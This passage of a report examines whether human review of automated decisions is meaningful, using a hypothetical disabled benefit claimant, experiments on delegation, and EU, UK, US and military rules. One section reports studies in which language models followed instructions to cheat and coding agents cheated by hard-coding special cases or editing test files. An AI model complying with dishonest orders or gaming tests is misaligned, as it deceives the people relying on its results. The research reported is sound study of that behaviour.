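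Nobody in these experiments used a dial to instruct a human, so the experiments do not show whether a vague hint to a subordinate would work equally well. Managers have long given people vague orders such as "just get the numbers down". However, Köbis and colleagues argue that designers can give machines a wider range of interfaces than people have for instructing each other, and some of these make vagueness the normal way to give an order.

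Some evidence suggests that the machine itself has an effect. In a further study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that it would be taxed at 35% and the tax given to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a chatbot to declare 82.9%. The difference is statistically reliable but small, although a two-point drop in declared income would matter to a government. In a supplementary study, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest one if it was a machine.

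People used intermediaries to avoid blame long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which people had to share money with a stranger. When they could hire someone else to decide for them, they tended to choose the person who gave away least, and the strangers received less than when people decided for themselves.

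Zoe Rahwan, who helped to lead the die-roll research, told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that using AI "creates a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". This differs slightly from distance between the person deciding and the person affected. A false die roll costs only the researchers money. Cheating in the tax game leaves less for the Red Cross, a more sympathetic victim, but there is still no particular person a participant could picture going without.

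It is hard to know whether these results apply to a decision like Ruth's. People may cheat a research budget because nobody gets hurt, and might be far more careful with a disabled woman's rent. But the people who set up benefit systems have much more at stake than 25 cents, and Ruth is no more visible to them than the Red Cross was to the participants. The experiments show that vague delegation makes it easier for people to do something they know is dishonest, but they do not measure whether it makes people more willing to harm someone.

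### Who refuses?

The human agents behaved very differently from the machines. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the written instructions. These agents earned five cents for every roll they reported as the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. They did not know whether the writer had been addressing a person or a chatbot.

Human agents and machines nearly always followed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat fully, 42% of the human agents complied and about half reported honestly, according to the paper and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, complied 93% of the time. In the tax game, 26% of human agents complied with a request to declare nothing, as did GPT-4 in 61% of its responses.

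The die-roll study is some of the best experimental support for keeping a person in the loop, because it shows intermediaries giving up money to avoid doing something wrong. They acted like the clerk in the earlier example who refuses to close Ruth's case. But when a second teacher gave the shocks in a version of Milgram's experiment, 37 of 40 people kept reading out the questions. The human agents in the die-roll study worked online for strangers, with no boss in the room and only a few cents to lose. A reviewer with a manager and a monthly target is somewhere between those agents and Milgram's participants.

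Köbis and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 refuse requests to cheat. Without an added message, Llama complied with 79% of requests for full cheating at dice and the other three with 98%. The researchers then added one of three messages. The mildest was a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the system instructions, which a deployer writes and the user does not see, or at the end of the user's request.

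GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received. The three newer models mostly went on cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's request. People who want a machine to cheat for them are unlikely to add one. A deployer could add the ban automatically, but would have to anticipate each kind of cheating.

These models, from 2023 and 2024, are now old. Newer, related experiments test whether models cheat at programming tasks. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions, with 60 trials each. It counts an agent as cheating if it wrote a special case into its code or changed the file containing the tests. Agents cheated in 64% of all trials, but the rate varied widely between versions. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of its trials. Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7%, and the three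 Claude 5.5 models that followed never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, cheated in every trial.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports a similar spread among seven models working in teams. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 45% of trials when its team-mate was honest and in 98% when its team-mate cheated.

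These results do not show how current models would handle the die-roll instructions, because an agent that takes no shortcuts of its own might still carry out a dishonest order. But they do make it unsafe to assume, as the 2025 results might suggest, that machines in general will do as they are told. Behavior depends greatly on which model the deployer buys. In the tests in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Claude Opus 5 disclosed the conflict in every trial, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than one in fifty. An agent that discloses the conflict is a little like the careful clerk who notices that something is wrong with Ruth's file and writes to ask.

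### How onlookers react

People may also behave well because they expect others to be angry if they don't. That restraint would weaken if the public were more forgiving of machines than of people.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies. In a typical one, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because female applicants had received low ratings at the first stage. Half read that a personnel specialist had given the ratings, and half that an algorithm had. Average outrage at the discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 73 when a person was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was.

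The first 240 participants in that study showed no statistically significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more and ended up with about 800. That would be a weakness if the result stood alone, but they found the same pattern in five further experiments on race, age and sex discrimination, including one with 1,503 people in Britain. The pattern also appeared among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms. The gap there was widest among those who said they knew most about AI, so ignorance of how algorithms work doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

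The difference appears to come from beliefs about motive. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, and the gap in outrage disappeared once the researchers controlled for this belief. The belief is reasonable, because a program that marks down women does not dislike them. But somebody trained the program, bought it and failed to check its results, and it matters for deployers whether people direct their anger at those responsible for these steps.

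The evidence on this is mixed. In one study, Bigman and colleagues measured anger at the company before and after participants learned of the discrimination. Beforehand, participants were angrier at the company that used an algorithm than at the one that used a specialist (24 against 11), apparently because they disliked the practice. Afterwards, the scores did not differ significantly (65 against 60). Anger rose less at the company with the algorithm, but only because it had started higher. When other participants compared two such companies, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly. In the last of the eight studies, people were also less likely to hold a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

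If the same holds for benefits, a newspaper story about a computer that stopped Ruth's payments would anger readers less than one about an official who stopped them, though readers might be just as angry with the agency. These studies record how people feel after reading a short invented story. Among the Norwegian employees, there was no significant difference in how much they wanted the company to apologise, hold an internal audit or hire more women.

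### When delegation makes people more cooperative

Acting through a machine can also improve behaviour. Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a game in which six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts zero, two or four units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything. Each player would like the others to pay, but if too many hold back, the group misses the target.

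When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person instead chose one of five artificial agents at the start and then watched it play, 13 of 15 groups did. The agents, labelled only with letters, ranged from one that never paid to one that always paid four. When people set an agent's rules themselves, 7 of 8 groups reached the target. These differences are suggestive at best, because chance could easily produce them with so few groups.

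Fernández Domingos and colleagues think that the agents worked as a commitment. People who play round by round may be tempted to hold back, or may stop paying out of anger when others pay too little, but people who have handed over to an agent can do neither. They also describe earlier work by Celso de Melo and colleagues, who found that people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them. People improved just as much when they had to state in advance what they would do in every situation, with no machine involved, so the benefit may come from planning ahead.

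This game differs from the die-roll task in ways that could explain the opposite results. Its players gained from cooperating, whereas die-rollers gained from cheating. The game's players also had to choose a definite pattern of behaviour, which leaves less room for self-deception than setting a dial marked "profit". Setting rules in advance could protect Ruth from a caseworker who has come to dislike her, but it would not help with her hospital stay, which nobody anticipated when writing the rule.

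Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, even though the groups with agents did better. In a version that mixed three humans with three agents, 80% of the humans in failed groups believed that humans had paid in more, when the agents had actually paid in slightly more.

### Watching from far away

Drone crews are far from their targets, but they watch them closely and may suffer because of what they see. Putting a machine between people therefore doesn't always weaken their feelings, and a good camera may even strengthen them. Ruth's reviewer sees much less than a drone crew does, just a score and two buttons.

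But the crews' distress does not show that watching restrained them. In Milgram's laboratory, teachers who could hear the learner through the wall often showed severe stress, and 25 of the 40 still went to 450 volts. Ruth's reviewer might feel much worse about stopping her payments if he had a photograph of her and a page about her illness, but he might still stop them, particularly if his manager expected him to.

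## What do laws require of human involvement?

Laws on automated decisions mostly regulate whether a person takes part and what powers that person has. Few require the person to learn anything about someone like Ruth Calder beyond what is already in her file. A deployer can therefore obey most of these laws and still leave a good deal of moral distance.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores for criminal defendants and for families reported to child welfare services. It sorts them by the main principle each emphasises.

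Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Kenya, Argentina, Mauritius, South Africa and the European Union prohibit such decisions by default. Brazil, Uganda and Québec allow them but require protections for the people affected. The most common protection, which twelve of the laws include, is a right to have a person review the decision afterwards.

Fourteen documents call for human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's choice is likely to have a high impact. All ten of the American risk-score documents are among the fourteen, and they cite discretion largely to defend the scores. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania answered critics of its child-welfare score by saying that supervisors had "full discretion" over which calls to investigate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin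 let judges consult risk scores in sentencing as long as the judges could decide how much weight to give them.

The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three common elements: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and considers other relevant information instead of relying on the output. He doubts people can do this reliably, and a later section covers his evidence.

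Lawmakers have since mixed these approaches. British law now treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement, which combines the first and third kinds of requirement.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law and has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using someone's data to evaluate or predict things about them.

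There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to contest the decision, give their point of view and get a human to intervene. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as medical records, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

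Deployers could avoid a rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". The EU's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in 2018, in guidance that Green quotes, by saying that human oversight counts only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision.

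The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would have imposed duties only on the bank, which could not explain the score because SCHUFA held the details. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

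The Court's SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for deployers to rely on a person at the last stage. A loan officer may open every file and have full authority to approve loans, but if she nearly always follows the score, the score SCHUFA's software produced earlier may legally count as the decision. The Court did not say how often someone must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. An officer could also agree with nearly every score because she has checked the cases and the scores are good.

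In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a company could claim that a contract made automation necessary even where a person could have taken the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states did not include the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

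The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White writes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks between the institutions must wait until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl expects Parliament to have one in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording.

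### The AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs and some systems that control access to essential services. Annex III, which lists these uses, includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits, so it covers the software at Ruth's agency.

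Human intervention does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. A provider, meaning the company that develops the system, can claim an exemption if the system only does a minor task, such as a narrow procedural one, but not if it profiles people, as Ruth's does.

Article 14 sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system involves. It has five paragraphs in the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

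1. Providers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.
2. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
3. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
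4. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.
5. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces, for example, the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities can escape this rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

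Only the fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires a person to approve an action before it is taken. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a gate, while a switch is enough to satisfy the other paragraphs. The fourth requires that overseers be able to reject an output, but not that they examine each one. Article 14 would allow Ruth's agency to let its software stop a thousand payments overnight while a trained official watched a dashboard and cancelled any stops that looked wrong.

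Article 14 is therefore not a human-in-the-loop requirement, although people often describe it as one. Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer, because an agency that wants to avoid its restrictions has to involve a person in the decision. The two laws apply together, so the overnight stoppages could satisfy the AI Act and still be illegal under the GDPR.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell Ruth that a high-risk system is making, or helping to make, the decision about her.

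Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, and sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with ninety seconds lacks "the necessary support", but that phrase is vague and open to interpretation. The agency must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. This could matter as much to Ruth as the reviewer does, since her trouble began with an attendance record that had no place for hospital stays.

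None of these duties applies to her agency yet. The rules for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later.

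The Act will apply to systems already in use on the new starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes. If Ruth's agency installed its software in 2026 and left it unchanged, it could wait nearly four years. A private employer with an old CV-sorting program might never have to comply.

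### The United Kingdom since February 2026

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones. Organisations previously needed one of three exceptions to fully automate an important decision. Now they can generally do so if they provide safeguards.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether there is meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

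Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as health data. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision based even partly on such data only if one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved. The second is that the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

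The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to inform the person about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, a government minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to demand more of reviewers, or to accept reviews that are little more than a formality.

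The same Act has a much weaker definition for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Ruth's reviewer, with ninety seconds and two buttons, has such an opportunity. The police have a stricter test, but they can omit the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if they promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement.

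The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has tried to explain what "meaningful" involves. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) dates from 31 March and was still a draft in June. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) The ICO says that the human should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
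- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, while the reviewer can still change it. Entering the data doesn't count as human involvement, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. The organisation should record how the human was involved.

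These criteria are demanding in some respects. They would exclude the senior official imagined earlier, who phones claimants each week but approves no individual cases, because his work comes too late to count as human involvement in the decisions.

In another respect the criteria are easy to meet. In one of the ICO's examples, a company's clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and the human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, without mentioning whether the manager asked the employee why she was late. A reviewer at Ruth's agency could similarly study her attendance record, understand the score and use his full authority without learning that she was in hospital.

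### Ruth's case under both sets of rules

Suppose Ruth lives in an EU country, and then suppose instead that she lives in Britain. The agency could let the software act alone, have a reviewer sign off without properly examining the case, or have a reviewer examine it properly.

| Who stops the payments | GDPR, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22C | AI Act, once it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software alone | Prohibited unless an exception applies, most likely a national law with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards, and with extra conditions if the decision uses health data | The agency must assign competent overseers who can intervene |
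| A reviewer who signs in ninety seconds and cannot open the file | Same as for the software alone | Same as for the software alone | Same duties, and the agency may be failing to meet them |
| A reviewer who examines the file and can refuse | Article 22 probably does not apply | The restrictions and safeguards do not apply | Same duties |

In the EU, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the official actually reviews it rather than just signing it. Ruth receives the same letter either way, with an official's name at the bottom. To show that the review was a token gesture, she would have to find out from the agency how long the official spent on it and what information he could access.

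SCHUFA might help Ruth if an outside contractor calculated the score and the reviewer nearly always followed it, because she could argue that the contractor's score was itself the decision. The agency would reply that the Court was considering contracts between lenders and customers, whereas her benefit comes from the state. If the agency calculates its own scores, she has less need of the judgment, because the same organisation has both the details of the calculation and the legal duties.

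Under the British rules, Article 22B applies if the software uses the medical report in Ruth's file. The agency would then need her explicit consent or a legal basis that also serves a substantial public interest. The Social Security Act 1998 already provides much of that basis, since it lets a computer make many benefit decisions if an official is responsible for running it. The agency could probably automate the stoppage lawfully if it gave Ruth the safeguards in Article 22C.

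If the software stops Ruth's payments on its own, Article 22C gives her the right to explain about the hospital and to have a person intervene. If a reviewer examines the file properly and agrees with the software, she loses those rights, although she can still appeal under ordinary benefit law. The law treats the review before the decision as a substitute for the hearing after it. This leaves Ruth worse off, because the reviewer had only the file, and the hearing would have brought out the missing fact about the hospital.

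She might still prefer the reviewer, because Article 22C does not require the agency to keep paying her while someone reconsiders the decision. A reviewer who thinks of writing to her can prevent the stoppage, but neither the EU nor the British rules plainly require him to write.

A simpler system might fall outside the British safeguards altogether. In the ICO's view, software that merely applies a simple rule set by a human is not making a decision. Its example is software that applies a shop's choice of which payment cards to accept. If Ruth's agency replaced the score with a rule that one missed reassessment stops the payments, it could claim that the official who wrote the rule had made the decision, years before Ruth went into hospital. The AI Act similarly does not cover software that only executes rules written by people.

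The agency's argument might well fail in Britain, because stopping a disabled woman's income is very different from declining a card, the guidance is a draft, and the Act has no exception for simple rules. But it would be odd if claimants had stronger rights against a program that weighed several facts about them than against one that considered only a single fact. The single-fact program is the purest case of what Villegas-Galaviz and Martin call principlism.

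### California and Colorado

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, so the rules depend heavily on the state and the industry. California's privacy regulator has issued rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules don't cover public agencies, so they would not apply to a decision like the one about Ruth's benefit.

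The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The review requirement goes further than the ICO's draft, which refers to the data and factors on which the decision was based. A manager who ignored a driver's message about a locked gate would struggle to claim he had reviewed all the relevant information.

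If no such person is involved, the business must notify people beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request and, in general, let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out in some cases, such as when it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. The rules cover independent contractors as well as employees. A Californian driver in Neddra Lira's position would be entitled either to a manager who had looked at her case properly or to these protections. The refusals that she and Stephen Normandin received from "SYAM" would not obviously count as an appeal.

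California has had a stricter rule for health insurance since January 2025. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change treatment on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Software may only assist them. The rule requires a human in the loop only for decisions that could hurt the patient, so an insurer can still approve treatment automatically.

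The law also requires the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer's software may not rely solely on group data. These rules are unusually close to Gilligan's wish that people attend to "the particular other", and they directly address the problem that Villegas-Galaviz sees in prediction from patterns. The law does not require anyone to speak to the patient, nor does it limit how many cases a doctor may decide in an hour.

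Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, provided for human involvement after a decision had been made. It let people appeal harmful decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, with human review if technically feasible. After strong opposition from business, legislators postponed the Act before it took effect.

### Military decisions

The AI Act does not apply to military systems, and the rules for weapons are looser than those for public benefits, even though weapons can do more harm. The best-known of these rules is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, whose January 2023 version requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

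The directive does not require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It allows such weapons if they are tested and, in many cases, reviewed by senior officials. The US government has explained that a commander can exercise human judgement without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding when, where and why to use it. In this report's terms, the commander may be over the loop while no one is in the loop.

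One practical reason for this is that a ship under attack by dozens of missiles may not have time for an officer to approve each interception. But the directive uses the same word, "appropriate", whether the target is a missile over the open sea or a person in a street, and it sets no minimum level of human involvement for either. It also does not require the commander to know anything specific about the people in the target area, although the laws of war separately require precautions to protect civilians.

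Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. China's account was more general and called for AI to remain "always under human control".

Even if both governments hold to what Bessent described, "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer turned the system on that morning. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that commitment in writing.

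## What makes human oversight meaningful?

Laws that call for "meaningful" human involvement rarely state what the person should achieve. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that nobody can judge whether adding a person has worked without knowing that goal. For example, an official who has to catch mistakes must be able to change the decision, while one who only has to explain it to the person affected must understand how the agency reached it but doesn't need the power to change it.

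### Nine roles

The legal scholars Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine reasons for putting a human in the loop. They do not claim the list is complete, and one person often has several roles at once.

| Role | What it could mean at Ruth's agency |
|---|---|
| Correcting | A reviewer changes a result that is mistaken, unsuited to Ruth's circumstances or biased |
| Resilience | Staff take over, or shut the program down, when it malfunctions |
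| Justifying | An official gives Ruth reasons for the decision |
| Protecting dignity | A person considers her case, so that the agency does not treat her as a mere record |
| Answering for the outcome | A named official takes the responsibility, or the blame |
| Standing in | The reviewer's presence shows the public that the agency has done something about the risks of automation |
| Slowing things down | Approval takes time, so the program cannot stop thousands of payments overnight |
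| Keeping a job (the "warm body" role) | The reviewers stay in work |
| Linking people to the system | A clerk types in Ruth's answers and tells her the result in plain words |

A reviewer may need to correct several kinds of problem. The program may have a fact wrong, for example if it recorded Ruth as absent on a day she attended. Its results may be statistically accurate and still reflect a bias that society rejects. Or a reasonable assumption may fail for one person. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion, when this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one. Ruth's case is similar. She did miss her appointment, so a reviewer who only checks the record for mistakes will find none.

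Dignity is harder to define. Some people hold that a human decision respects Ruth simply because a human made it. Crootof and colleagues lean towards a weaker claim, that the person protects her dignity by doing something useful, such as considering her circumstances or letting her contest the result. On that view, a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading does nothing for her dignity. Crootof and colleagues also suspect that many people now in the loop are mainly stand-ins.

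A design that suits one role can work against another. An agency that wants claimants to get a kind explanation might hire good communicators but give them no control over payments. Like a clerk at an American vehicle-licensing office, they could only tell Ruth that the computer won't allow anything else. An agency that wants to slow decisions down might make every change to a payment wait two days for approval. This would give Ruth time to object before her money stopped, but if it stopped anyway, she would have to wait two days after someone found the mistake for her payments to restart.

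Keeping a human in the loop to protect jobs can make decisions worse. Doctors have an interest in arguing that software needs a doctor to check it, but patients are worse off if doctors' involvement injures more of them than it saves. A loss of accuracy may be easier to defend if human involvement protects people's dignity. Crootof and colleagues think there might be a case for keeping human judges at the centre of sentencing even if software predicted reoffending better than they did.

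Making people answer for their decisions can also stop them from correcting errors. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider reviewers who must file a report whenever they override the system. Such reviewers may let an output stand if they doubt they could explain rejecting it. Ruth's reviewer may have only a hunch that she was ill. If he has to defend the hunch in writing but can approve the stoppage with one click, he will probably approve it. The agency could remove this bias by asking for a sentence of explanation either way, though that would take more of his time.

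Crootof and colleagues want legislators to state the human reviewer's intended role, or to require the organisations that design and use these systems to state it. A deployer would be reluctant to write that its reviewers are there to take the blame. If it said they were there to correct errors, a regulator could ask whether they had the means to do so.

### Four conditions for a reviewer

Sterz and colleagues, whose fields include computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, start from a single purpose, which is reducing risk. They argue that a person can serve it only by meeting four conditions:

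- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do what the role requires.

Suppose Ruth's reviewer meets all four. He opens her file, sees that she has multiple sclerosis and wonders whether she was too ill to attend. He puts the stoppage on hold and writes to her. She replies that she was in hospital, and he books another assessment.

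Suppose the "hold" button only sends the case to another queue, and the program still stops the payment on Friday. The reviewer knows what to do and tries to do it, but Ruth loses her money anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option, as distinct from a real option that is merely unattractive. If the button works but his manager complains whenever he presses it, the reviewer still has causal power, but the agency has given him a reason not to use it.

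If the reviewer can put a case on hold but cannot open the file, he sees only a score and a missed appointment. He might hold every case, which would protect Ruth but halt the agency's work, or he might approve every case. Giving him the file helps, although it doesn't mention Ruth's hospital stay either. He doesn't need to know about the stay in advance, as long as he knows that sick people miss appointments and has some way to ask her why she missed hers.

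A reviewer's self-control depends heavily on the job. By four in the afternoon the reviewer has looked at two hundred cases, nearly all of them routine, and Ruth's case passes while he is thinking about dinner. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that no ordinary person could keep paying attention. Exhaustion also makes people lose attention.

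Finally, suppose he is alert and well informed, but the agency pays him a bonus for each case he closes. Writing to Ruth would keep her case open for a fortnight, so he stops her payments instead. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one manager has to find the best candidates and guard against unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to use it.

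The conditions also help settle who deserves blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for how they handle a risk, whatever their intentions. The reviewer with the bonus is therefore responsible for what happens to Ruth. The reviewer who could not open the file is much less responsible, or not responsible at all, even though the agency recorded the click under his name. Several people can be responsible at once, so the managers who denied him the file may also be responsible.

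This account leaves it to judgement how much knowledge is "sufficient" and which intentions are "fitting". Sterz and colleagues left these words vague on purpose, because someone who supervises a factory robot needs different things from someone who checks university applications. But a deployer can exploit this by declaring that two minutes is sufficient. The conditions also apply to one person at a time. In an office, one employee may know about the hospital while another controls the payments, and whether Ruth benefits then depends on whether they talk to each other.

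### Tracking and tracing

People can also try to keep control of a system without approving each of its decisions. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two requirements for this, tracking and tracing, which Crick (2026) summarises in *Human rights in the loop*. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. Tracing means that its behaviour leads back to people who can understand their part in it and bear responsibility for the consequences.

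Suppose the official who wrote the rule about missed appointments still works at Ruth's agency. She understands how the rule works, signed it and will defend it before a parliamentary committee. The system meets the tracing requirement because the person who answers for it is easy to find. But it fails the tracking requirement because it treats a woman in hospital like someone who forgot her appointment.

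A different agency buys a program that learned from thousands of old cases. It happens to detect signs of a hospital stay, such as a sudden gap in pharmacy records, and doesn't stop those claimants' payments. Ruth would keep her money there, because the system tracks, or responds to, the reason that matters in her case. But its decisions can't be traced to anyone who understands them, since the supplier has gone out of business and nobody at the agency knows why the program keeps paying some people. If the pharmacies change how they keep records and the program begins stopping sick people's payments, no one will understand what went wrong or feel responsible for it.

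Ruth is better off with the untraceable program, at least until the pharmacy records change. Tracing becomes more important over time, because someone has to notice when a system stops responding to the right reasons. Neither requirement depends on a person approving each case. The senior official from the earlier example, who can change the program's threshold, could satisfy both.

Whether a program is under meaningful human control depends largely on whose reasons it should respond to. A program that stops as many payments as possible responds very well to one human reason, a finance minister's wish to save money. Anyone who concludes that such a program is not under meaningful control has to argue first that Ruth's illness should count for more than the minister's savings in deciding her case. Whether it should is a moral and political question, which engineers cannot answer by improving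 the program.

### From the reviewer to the office

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for dividing oversight among several people. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law. It separates the task layer, where people and software do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. Both layers include technology, staff and an organisation with its own rules and resources.

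They then divide the oversight layer into at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a reviewer holds back a decision to stop Ruth's payments. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases. An analyst at the agency might notice that appeals from people with long-term illnesses nearly always succeed, and have someone change the rule. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, so a compliance officer could order the agency to retrain the program even if its managers didn't want to.

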